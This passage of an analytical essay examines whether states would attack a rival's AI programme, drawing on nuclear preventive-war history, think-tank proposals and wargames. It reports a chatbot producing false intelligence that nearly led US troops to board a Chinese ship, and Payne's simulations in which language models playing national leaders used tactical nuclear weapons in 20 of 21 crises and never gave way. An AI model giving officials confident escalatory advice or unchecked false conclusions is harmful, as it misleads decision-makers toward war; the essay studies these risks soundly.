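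Mills also provides some support for Hendrycks and Khoja. If more than two dozen people will discuss secret models with a journalist, a competent intelligence service can probably learn at least as much.

Research was clearly becoming more automated, but progress was poorly measured. By late 2026 AI wrote most of the leading laboratories' code and did a growing share of their research, but an outsider could not work out a value for f from either fact. A company whose AI writes nearly all its code may still depend on a few people to decide which experiments are worth running, and those people limit how fast it can go. A rival would most need to know when the company stopped depending on them, which the company itself might not notice at once.

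### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military received a false warning about a ship's cargo, which is much easier to check than an AI programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, describes an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed troops prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced it with the help of AI. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the officials called the operation off.

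The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which summarises the CNN story, explains that the analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined classified and public information and produced a false conclusion. The analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to put the report into the standard format, and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders then treated it like any other report. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, and that the military had no common rules for catching AI mistakes when it chooses targets.

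CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, went further and wrote that the incident could have led to human extinction. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false report. How China would have responded is unknown. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying, and that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment.

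The incident shows how a weak guess can come to look like a solid warning as people pass it on. In the earlier example, the probability of danger was only 16% given one set of warning signs. A second, independent set of the same quality would raise it to about 62%. If both sets came from the same mistaken answer, the second would add nothing, but an official reading two well-formatted reports might not know they shared a source.

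People may also be poor at catching such mistakes. Defense One (2026) described Wharton research in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Deliberate deception makes the task harder. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, warned in August that simple AI tools were weakening leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, 2026). A government could then make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true warning as fake.

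Officials caught the error about the ship because they could compare the report with the intelligence behind it, and did so before anyone boarded. A government told that a rival's AI was about to make its own missiles useless would have no record like a cargo manifest to check the claim against. If it believed it had only weeks to act, it might not take the time to look again.

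## What past attempts to stop a rival's weapons show

Since 1945, several governments have watched a rival work toward a weapon that they thought would permanently change the balance of power. Their responses are the best available evidence of how a state falling behind in AI might behave, although nearly all the cases concern nuclear weapons.

### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American officials knew the monopoly would end, and some feared what Moscow would do afterwards. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten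 Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

President Truman made no such threat. Even in mid-1948, he had only about 50 atomic bombs. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30–40% without forcing it to surrender, and the Red Army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. The United States also seemed to have plenty of time. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but they tested one about two months later. In 1950 the government's policy paper NSC 68 rejected preventive war on practical and moral grounds. That year the Air Force also suspended the head of its Air War College for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

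In this case the leading state was the one considering force. The Soviet Union, which was behind, is the closer parallel to a state lagging in AI, and Stalin didn't threaten war to stop American production. He ordered a crash programme and used spies inside the Manhattan Project, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design. Meanwhile he kept a large army in Europe and acted in public as if the bomb hardly mattered. He also turned down an American plan for international control, under which the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first, and neither side trusted the other enough to make its concession first.

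### China's bomb

President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would dominate Asia. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials then studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

American officials knew a good deal about China's nuclear programme, but some of what they believed was wrong. Satellites had photographed the test site at Lop Nur, yet in August 1964 intelligence analysts thought a test unlikely before the end of the year. They expected China to use plutonium and did not realise how much progress it had made with enriched uranium. A State Department study concluded that an attack might miss undiscovered facilities, would only delay the programme, and wasn't worth the risk because a few Chinese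 bombs would hardly alter the balance. In September President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test than start an unprovoked attack. China tested a bomb on 16 October.

The Soviet Union came closer to making a threat in 1969, when China already had a small nuclear arsenal. After deadly border clashes, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. Moscow let other hints reach Beijing. That autumn China agreed to border talks, perhaps because of these hints, but it kept building nuclear weapons.

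### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. Specialists still argue about whether Iraq could have made enough plutonium unnoticed, because French technicians worked at the site and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspected it.

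Iraq then tried to enrich uranium in secret. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes this effort as extremely difficult. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when it lost the Gulf War and inspectors found a much bigger programme than outsiders had suspected. It's hard to say how much the raid delayed Iraq. Iraq lost what might have been the quicker route to a bomb, but it put far more people and money into enrichment, which nobody was watching.

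Syria secretly built a reactor in the desert with North Korean help. Israel discovered it in 2007 and asked the United States to bomb it. President George W. Bush refused because his analysts were sure that Syria had a reactor but not that it had a weapons programme. Israel bombed the reactor that September and said nothing publicly for more than ten years. This allowed Syria to pretend that nothing important had happened, and it didn't retaliate. CSIS notes that Syria never rebuilt the reactor. The raid is the best example of an attack that succeeded quickly and with little harm to the attacker, though the civil war that began in 2011 would probably have stopped the project anyway.

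### Iran

Attempts to stop Iran's nuclear program began with sabotage. The Stuxnet worm broke about a thousand centrifuges around 2010, but within a few years Iran had installed many more than it had lost. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant. Days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, its highest level yet and close to weapons grade.

Diplomacy had removed more of Iran's enriched uranium. *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities* (Bunn, 2026) recounts that under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran sent 97% of its enriched uranium to Russia and accepted unusually thorough inspections. President Trump left the deal in his first term, and Iran then built up the stockpile that later became the main worry.

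In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days and killed several leading scientists. The United States also sent seven B-2 bombers, which dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the underground plants. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. Officials and analysts have since disagreed about how long the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program.

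| Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|
| US intelligence, before the attacks | 3–6 months for Iran to build a bomb |
| US intelligence, after the attacks | 9–12 months to build a bomb |
| Two independent experts, James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis | Able to build one within a year |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked early report | Programme set back several months |
| Pentagon, later | Programme set back up to two years |
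| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Programme set back "many years" |

The first two rows imply a delay of about six months and come from a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. The Pentagon's figure appears in Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026). CSIS explains much of the disagreement by distinguishing between rebuilding an entire industry, which would take Iran a long time, and making one bomb from uranium it has already enriched, which might not. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* adds that American and Israeli analysts start from different doctrines and tolerances for risk.

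The second war added little delay. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and after two months American intelligence still estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a bomb. American forces had mostly hit conventional targets, and there were few nuclear targets left that they could safely reach. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told senators in June 2025 that the United States could not destroy the deepest facilities at Isfahan, where much of the uranium probably lies. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that most of the uranium is in cylinders the size of scuba tanks, which people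 could carry away if they could get into the tunnels.

Some analysts think the delay is longer. *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) puts it at three to five years. The former UN inspector David Albright told Reuters that the killing of scientists had made an Iranian bomb less certain to work. Intelligence estimates of the shortest route to a bomb may not account for that kind of damage.

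The attacks also left outsiders knowing less about Iran's nuclear program. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) quotes Western governments complaining that the agency had been unable to track the uranium for a year and a half. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran said talks about monitoring could not proceed while Trump was threatening more attacks.

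Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will push states to accept inspection. Iran's behavior is evidence against that, but it isn't decisive, because Iran had restricted inspectors before the bombing and may be using the threats as an excuse.

Force has not produced a settlement either. In June 2026 the United States and Iran reached a preliminary deal, and the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). By July American forces were striking again. American analysts doubted that the strikes would soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* reports that they also believed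 Iran's new supreme leader wanted a bomb more than his father had. In November the two sides were negotiating quietly to avoid more fighting.

### Which programmes states attack

Attacks on nuclear programs are rare. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Several took place during wars that had started for other reasons.

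In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so, to find out what sets the targets apart. The rejected attacks matter because a list of actual raids would leave out decisions like Johnson's. Fuhrmann and Kreps then tested statistically whether states were more likely to attack when they felt more threatened and less likely when they expected worse consequences.

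Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, when they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fear of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to hold them back.

One measure Fuhrmann and Kreps used was violent conflict between the two states, which had an estimated effect of 2.845 (standard error 1.006). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so violent rivals are clearly more likely to be targeted, but how much more likely is uncertain. Other researchers later reproduced these figures from the original data and code but, according to the record of that check, did not test whether the result holds under different assumptions.

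This supports MAIM's prediction that frightened states will act even when doing so could harm them. But the targets had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers risked only non-nuclear retaliation.

### Cuba

Both superpowers had nuclear weapons in October 1962, but the United States had far more. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, within reach of American cities, to protect the island from an American invasion and make up some of the Soviet disadvantage. Kennedy feared the missiles' military effect and what allies and voters would think if he let them stay.

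American spy planes photographed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, so Kennedy knew what to demand and could check whether Khrushchev complied. He did not know that about 40,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, several times the American estimate, or that they had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons. An invasion, which several of his advisers wanted, might have started a nuclear war that neither leader had chosen.

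Kennedy blockaded Cuba and prepared to attack it. Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles there in return for a public promise not to invade and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The pressure worked, but Kennedy also made concessions, and he was asking for the removal of a few dozen missiles that ships could carry home in plain view. The Soviet Union then spent the rest of the decade building up its nuclear forces towards parity, so the withdrawal did not settle the balance of power.

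Scholars still disagree about whether American nuclear superiority helped. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that Kennedy himself concluded it was useless. They think supporters of superiority wrongly assume that weapons suited to deterrence are equally good for extracting concessions.

### Whether nuclear powers get their way

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state backed a demand with a threat of military force. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a demand is persuasive if the state making it could seize what it wants anyway, or could punish a refusal without much harm to its own interests. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing things, and using them would badly damage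 the user's own interests. *Standoffs*, a chapter in their 2017 book, adds that states making such demands have rarely mentioned nuclear weapons explicitly.

Matthew Kroenig got a different result when he asked whether the state with the larger nuclear arsenal is more likely to win a crisis. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), which covers 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises, finds that it is, even after allowing for conventional strength. In a later analysis, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, states with larger arsenals were over ten times more likely than their opponents to achieve their basic goals. Kroenig argues from brinkmanship that a state can run a greater risk of nuclear war if it expects to suffer less in one.

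The two findings can both be true. Having nuclear weapons might not help a state extract concessions from other states in general, but having more of them than a nuclear-armed opponent might help against that opponent. The studies also define success differently. A state that only wants to keep what it has can achieve its basic goals in a crisis without winning any concessions.

Kroenig's dataset is small, however. Suppose, hypothetically, that the 52 pairings are 26 confrontations counted once from each side, and that the superior state won 13 and the inferior state won one. Recoding one of the 13 as a draw would only lower the ratio from 13 to 1 to 12 to 1, but recoding two as victories for the inferior state would lower it to less than 4 to 1. An essay for the Stimson Center similarly argues that conclusions about nuclear leverage depend on a few key cases. *How to Think About Nuclear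 Crises* (2019) argues that crises follow several different logics, which would explain why the results change with the choice of cases and how researchers code them.

In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser think both sides of the debate neglect the disputes that never become crises.

| | Nuclear-armed state | State without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
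| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Rival gives way before any threat | 60 | 20 |
| Threats made | 40 | 80 |
| Threats that succeed | 12 (30%) | 24 (30%) |
| Disputes won in all | 72 | 44 |

Researchers who counted only the threats would miss quiet concessions and conclude that nuclear weapons made no difference. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this, but nobody can list every quiet concession.

Both findings are discouraging for a state behind in AI. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, its nuclear weapons won't help it make the leader stop. Kroenig's finding, if correct, would favor the state with the larger arsenal, and America's is several times the size of China's. Russia, which has the most warheads, would be better placed than China. China might start a crisis despite its smaller arsenal. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* reports that a state's larger arsenal does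 not make a nuclear-armed opponent less likely to start one.

### The Soviet response to "Star Wars"

The closest precedent for fear of an AI lead is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to develop defences that would make nuclear missiles useless. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, replied within days that the plan was an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union. Even a shield too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

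Soviet leaders feared that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defense program, would make their nuclear deterrent ineffective, and the United States was ahead in computing and electronics. Reagan promised to share the finished system. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share dairy equipment. The exchange illustrates how little a rival trusts a promise to share technology later.

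As far as anyone knows, Moscow never threatened to attack the laboratories or go to war over SDI. It worked on countermeasures and its own space weapons, including a prototype laser platform that it launched in 1987 but that failed to reach orbit. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev also offered enormous cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would keep SDI research in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the talks collapsed.

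In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) as a condition for an agreement on medium-range missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed that treaty in December. Soviet scientists had been telling their government that decoys and extra warheads would cost much less than the defences needed to stop them, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov called SDI a "Maginot line in space". The United States spent about $30 billion on SDI before renaming it and scaling it back in 1993, without having deployed a shield.

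The US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) shows that a nuclear power can live for years with the fear of losing its deterrent if it has time and an affordable reply. The Soviet Union had both, because it had roughly 10,000 long-range warheads and any shield would have needed years of visible testing and construction. If an AI system found a way to disarm a rival within months, the rival would have neither the time nor the reassurance that Soviet scientists eventually gave Gorbachev.

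### How far the cases carry over to AI

Set side by side, the cases suggest that states use force mainly against programmes whose owners can't do them much harm in return.

| State that felt threatened, and its rival | Did the rival have nuclear weapons? | What the threatened state did |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union (1945–49) | No | Neither threatened nor attacked |
| United States, China (1963–64) | No | Considered an attack |
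| Israel, Iraq and Syria (1981, 2007) | No | Attacked |
| United States and Israel, Iran (2025–26) | No | Attacked |
| United States, Soviet Union (Cuba) | Yes | Blockaded and threatened, then bargained |
| Soviet Union, China (1969) | Yes | Hinted at an attack |
| Soviet Union, United States (SDI) | Yes | Bargained and prepared countermeasures |

Conventional forces can also protect a state from attack. In 1948, before it had a bomb, the Soviet Union was safe partly because its army could have taken Western Europe. Nuclear weapons, meanwhile, don't protect everything a state owns. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, and in 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers built to carry nuclear weapons. Both attacks came during wars already under way.

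Three cases with nuclear-armed rivals are far too few to show that a lagging state would hold back. Even if the chance of an attack had been 63% in each case, there would have been about a 5% chance of no attack in any of them. Ten cases without an attack would be about as likely if the chance in each were 26%. The Cuban missile crisis also came so close to war that counting it as a peaceful case is generous.

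The record of what governments considered is incomplete too. Americans learned the details of the 1964 discussions only decades later, when officials released the documents, and much of what Soviet and Chinese leaders discussed remains secret. Researchers know of nearly every air raid but only some of the plans that leaders rejected, so they may overestimate how often governments that consider an attack carry it out.

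The biggest difference is that a government that stopped its best AI developers would give up economic growth as well as military power. More than a billion people use AI, while Iraq's reactor served no customers. Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 also targeted a bottleneck, because a country with one reactor has nowhere else to make plutonium. AI has bottlenecks too, but unlike a stock of uranium, a finished model can be copied.

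Governments trying to stop Iraq, Syria or Iran could also cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which all three had promised not to build nuclear weapons. No comparable treaty forbids states from building superintelligence, so a lagging state would have to justify its threat on other grounds.

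## Would today's powers escalate, and would the leader give way?

No nuclear power has publicly threatened to attack another for building superintelligence. A government may keep quiet because it doesn't take the danger seriously or because it wants to keep its options open, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The rest of the evidence comes from official statements about AI, proposals by researchers outside government, and games. Patell and Guest note that authors who write about preventive war over AI "vary dramatically" in how likely they think it is.

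### What Washington and Beijing have said

Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States will stay ahead of China. He has not explained what Washington would do if China took the lead, or how it would use a decisive advantage of its own. An official in Beijing could still conclude from the slogan that any country that fails to win the AI race will lose.

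The two governments have also begun to talk. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for more talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank.

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that need not mean racing to build AGI. Stokes, who finds some truth in each of several readings of Chinese policy, concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, Beijing currently has little reason to risk a war over American progress. But it could change its mind, and the later it does,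 the less time it will have to try milder measures than war.

Some Chinese experts publicly favour talks. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts that no major power wants to fall behind in AI. It argues that the worst risks cross borders, so AI safety should be an important topic whenever senior Chinese and American officials meet, and it describes China as open to dialogue. This is much better evidence of what Chinese experts want foreigners to hear than of military planning.

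A nuclear threat over AI would be awkward for China because it has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. The United States has made no such promise. A Chinese government that feared for its survival might abandon the pledge, but giving up a policy more than 60 years old would probably show Washington how seriously it took the danger.

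### Which state is likelier to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) used three scenarios to examine whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

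Their framework, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, has four variables. Leaders consider what kind of shift in power they expect, how well the available ways of preventing it would work, and what they would lose by using them. They also consider whether conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as a series of excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

An invented example shows how these variables could favour the monopolist. Let h be the chance that a harmful shift in power will come if the state does nothing, L the loss it would then suffer, s the chance that an attack would prevent the shift, and C the cost of attacking, including the risk of a wider war. Attacking looks better than waiting when

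h × s × L > C

| | Lagging state, facing a project close to AGI | State with an AGI monopoly, facing a follower |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful shift (h) | 40% | 80% |
| Loss if it comes (L) | 100 | 60 |
| Chance that an attack prevents it (s) | 30% | 60% |
| Expected loss avoided | 12 | 28.8 |
| Cost of attacking (C) | 50 | 40 |

Neither state attacks, but the one with a monopoly on AGI comes much closer to doing so. It has less to lose if its rival catches up, because the rival would become its equal rather than its master. But it has seen what AGI can do, so it is more certain that the shift in power matters, and its own AGI might make an attack more likely to succeed and retaliation easier to withstand. The lagging state would have to attack a stronger opponent because of a forecast about a technology that nobody has built.

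The example also shows why fear alone may not be enough to make the lagging state attack. If it became 90% sure that it would be dominated, the loss it could expect to avoid would rise to 27, still well below the cost. It would attack only if it also came to believe that an attack was about twice as likely to work as it had thought, which would raise the figure to 54. The RAND analysis, in a passage Clark quotes, similarly says that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expect ruin and also believe force can prevent it without causing a general war.

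A lagging state has to consider that the leader might attack it, as well as whether to attack the leader. An essay in Lawfare argues that a country with AGI might have an incentive to launch a war of conquest before its rivals catch up, but that at least the United States and Russia can already destroy the planet with nuclear weapons. A lagging state's nuclear arsenal is better suited to deterring such an attack than to stopping the leader's research, because the threat is to retaliate if the leader starts a war.

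### The beliefs that raise the odds

According to the RAND analysis that Clark quotes, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first state to develop it will keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, a state that is behind can expect to catch up, so it has less reason to attack.

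Many AI experts hold at least one of these beliefs. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Political leaders may never read such a survey, and those who do might reasonably discount it, since the experts were predicting the effects of AI that had not been built.

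Clark sees a dilemma in telling officials how powerful AI might become, since this would help them prepare but might also make them more willing to attack. Keeping them uninformed seems a poor solution, because they would probably find out eventually, perhaps from a rival's success during a crisis, without having had time to negotiate. An accurate account of AI's power would also give them the reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive.

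In *Averting Attacks Against AGI Development*, a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential to an insecure rival. He admits that the American government has only limited influence over what foreign governments hear about AGI, because companies and individuals seeking investment have a strong incentive to make it sound as powerful as possible.

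### Why a small attack is likelier than a large one

Mueller argues that AI can cause a war only if it gives a government a reason to use force and deterrence then fails. Much of the writing on AI and war concentrates on the first condition. Mueller points out that states have always had plenty of reasons to dislike one another, yet interstate wars are rare. He expects wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter because the harm they would do is so obvious, and he thinks leaders usually avoid large risks when they can see them.

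China's leaders might not want to attack the American AI industry. They might let American companies do the expensive pioneering work and learn from it through espionage, expecting China to be better at using AGI. A preventive attack would then be counterproductive. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

Mueller assumes that AGI will not appear before the 2030s and that economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to absorb it. A faster transition would make an attack more likely, since rapid change is one of the dangers Burdette and Demelash identify. Mueller remarks that when major wars do happen, clever leaders with fairly good information have usually made poor decisions, and he doubts that AI will change this.

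Smaller attacks are harder to rule out. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about mutual sabotage would discourage an expensive attack, but Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would cost very little, and a state has little reason to pass up one of these even if it will probably fail. Suppose stopping a project is worth $100 million to a lagging state. A cyberattack with only a 1% chance of success is worth trying if it costs less than $1 million.

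So Wildeford and Delaney could be right that sabotage won't stop anyone, and states might still attempt it regularly. MAIM's defenders could then cite the attacks as evidence that their prediction was correct, although the attacks would not be deterring anything.

Secrecy makes small attacks harder to deter. Few states could fire missiles at American data centres, and radar would show which one had. But a state that corrupts training data or bribes an engineer may reasonably hope never to be found out. Mueller adds that an attack small enough to hide may also be too small to do much damage. It can still make a later crisis more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation unaware that a rival had compromised its systems, and that both sides might then expect to win.

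### An American proposal to prepare for intervention

The United States leads in AI, but some American experts are already considering what it should do if China moves ahead. Stokes's CNAS report divides the competition into four phases: first both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is on the verge of building it, then only one has it, and finally both do. An attack to prevent a monopoly would come in the second phase, and an attack to preserve one would come in the third. Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if nobody can observe its arrival.

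The report's executive summary recommends diplomatic channels with allies and China to discuss AI, including the possible arrival of AGI. It also recommends better tracking of what goes into building AGI and of when frontier systems pass important thresholds. Under its recommendations, the United States would be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds AGI first. The government would also hold an exercise to work out in what circumstances and how it would intervene to keep China from building AGI.

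The summary does not explain what intervention would mean. According to press coverage of the report, Stokes wrote that in some circumstances the government should consider extreme actions, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, and that the strikes could come before China had developed AGI. Government agencies would have to decide which sites to attack and with what weapons, while considering the risk of a general war. The reported proposal is to consider strikes, not a recommendation to carry them out, and the think tank's report is not government policy.

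Stokes's own analysis gives Washington a reason to be cautious. He argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate others. It would have to turn the technology into wealth, military strength or influence at a lower cost than by other means, and it might sometimes fail. The case for a preventive strike would therefore depend on two uncertain forecasts, that China was about to build AGI and that it could then use AGI to overpower the United States. If the first had a 50% chance of being right, and the second had a 50% chance given the first, the danger would have a 25% chance of appearing.

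The proposal also makes diplomacy harder. Stokes is probably right that rivalry and coordination will be in constant tension and that governments must manage both. But China would have trouble telling an exercise meant to explore a remote possibility from preparation for an attack. If it prepared in response, each government would have new evidence of the other's hostility.

### What people do in games

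Since 2019 a group of academics has developed *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which players use cards and dice to explore possible futures of AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the project supports the common worry that runaway competition will lead people to adopt unsafe technology recklessly. In at least one other tabletop game, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres removed much of the world's computing power. MIRI's games, by contrast, ended in delay rather than a halt.

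*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which use a different format. Participants face a scenario that is both an acute crisis for the United States and a sign that AI is on the way to transforming the world. A simulated national security adviser then leads them through what it means and how the government should respond. Such exercises are good for finding gaps in a government's plans, but they can't reveal much about what Chinese leaders would do.

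A more basic limit of all these games is that the players know the session will end in a few hours and nobody will die, so escalation has less serious consequences for them than it would in real life. The designers also choose how effective each attack is and how much time the players have. A game designed to study an AI race is likely to include one, even if real governments would never start it. The results are most useful when players do something the designers didn't expect, or when experienced officials can't agree on who has the authority to act.

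### Language models and nuclear weapons

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models take turns playing the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 crises, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. No model gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence.

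Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several crises much like the simulated ones. If human leaders used nuclear weapons in 95% of crises, they would have about one chance in 8,000 of getting through even three without using them. The models had no cities to lose and no officers who might refuse an order. They were trained on human writing, which includes a great deal of fiction and strategic theory in which nuclear war begins. The 21 simulated crises also involved only three models, so they provide much less evidence than 21 different leaders would.

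The experiment is more informative about the models. An official who asked one for advice during a crisis might receive confident arguments for escalation and could mistake them for neutral analysis. Rendall and colleagues cite Payne's earlier argument that AI was poorly suited to tasks requiring empathy and an understanding of context. He thought an AI system that assumed rational opponents might have made mistakes over Cuba that American and Soviet officials avoided. The simulations can't settle that question, because a different prompt or a newer model might produce different behavior, but they are a good reason to test such systems before officials rely on them.

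### Would the leader give way?

Delaney estimated a roughly 60% chance that the United States would back down if a lagging state made a serious threat. His main reason was that Americans would much rather avoid a major war. That is plausible, but a country can dislike war and still refuse to give in.

Public aversion to war also depends on who would suffer. In an experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, about 60% of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians if the alternative was a ground war in which 20,000 American soldiers would die. Americans would probably be much more cautious about fighting China, which, unlike Iran, could answer with nuclear weapons. An attack that killed Americans might quickly make the public less cautious. Mueller mentions Japan in 1941 as a state that desperation led into a disastrous war. Japan's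 leaders hoped that the United States would eventually settle for a compromise, but the attack on Pearl Harbor made Americans far less willing to accept one.

The leader can make threats of its own. Mueller thinks crippling the American AI industry would take more than a few small strikes, and that America's nuclear and conventional forces do much to discourage a larger attack on its infrastructure. China's forces protect its AI industry in a similar way, despite its smaller arsenal. Neither country could credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for damage below some level, and nobody knows exactly what that level is.

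Threatening only to attack the other side's AI programme in return may not deter a state that is losing the race. In Mueller's chess analogy, that state might gladly trade its rook for the leader's queen. If the leader has AI capacity worth 10 and its rival has 6, an exchange that destroys 5 of the leader's and 2 of the rival's narrows the gap from 4 to 1. To deter its rival, the leader would have to threaten something outside AI. Carrying out that threat would do the leader more harm, so the rival might doubt that it would follow through.

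The leader will also have doubts about the lagging state's threat. A Hoover Institution paper (2026) recalls that Henry Kissinger identified this problem in 1957. Threats to use strategic nuclear weapons lacked credibility because the risk of Armageddon was so high, and the United States moved to "flexible response", which added options that relied on smaller nuclear weapons. MAIM's ladder would similarly give a lagging state steps it could plausibly take, although the leader might decide it could live with the consequences of the lower ones.

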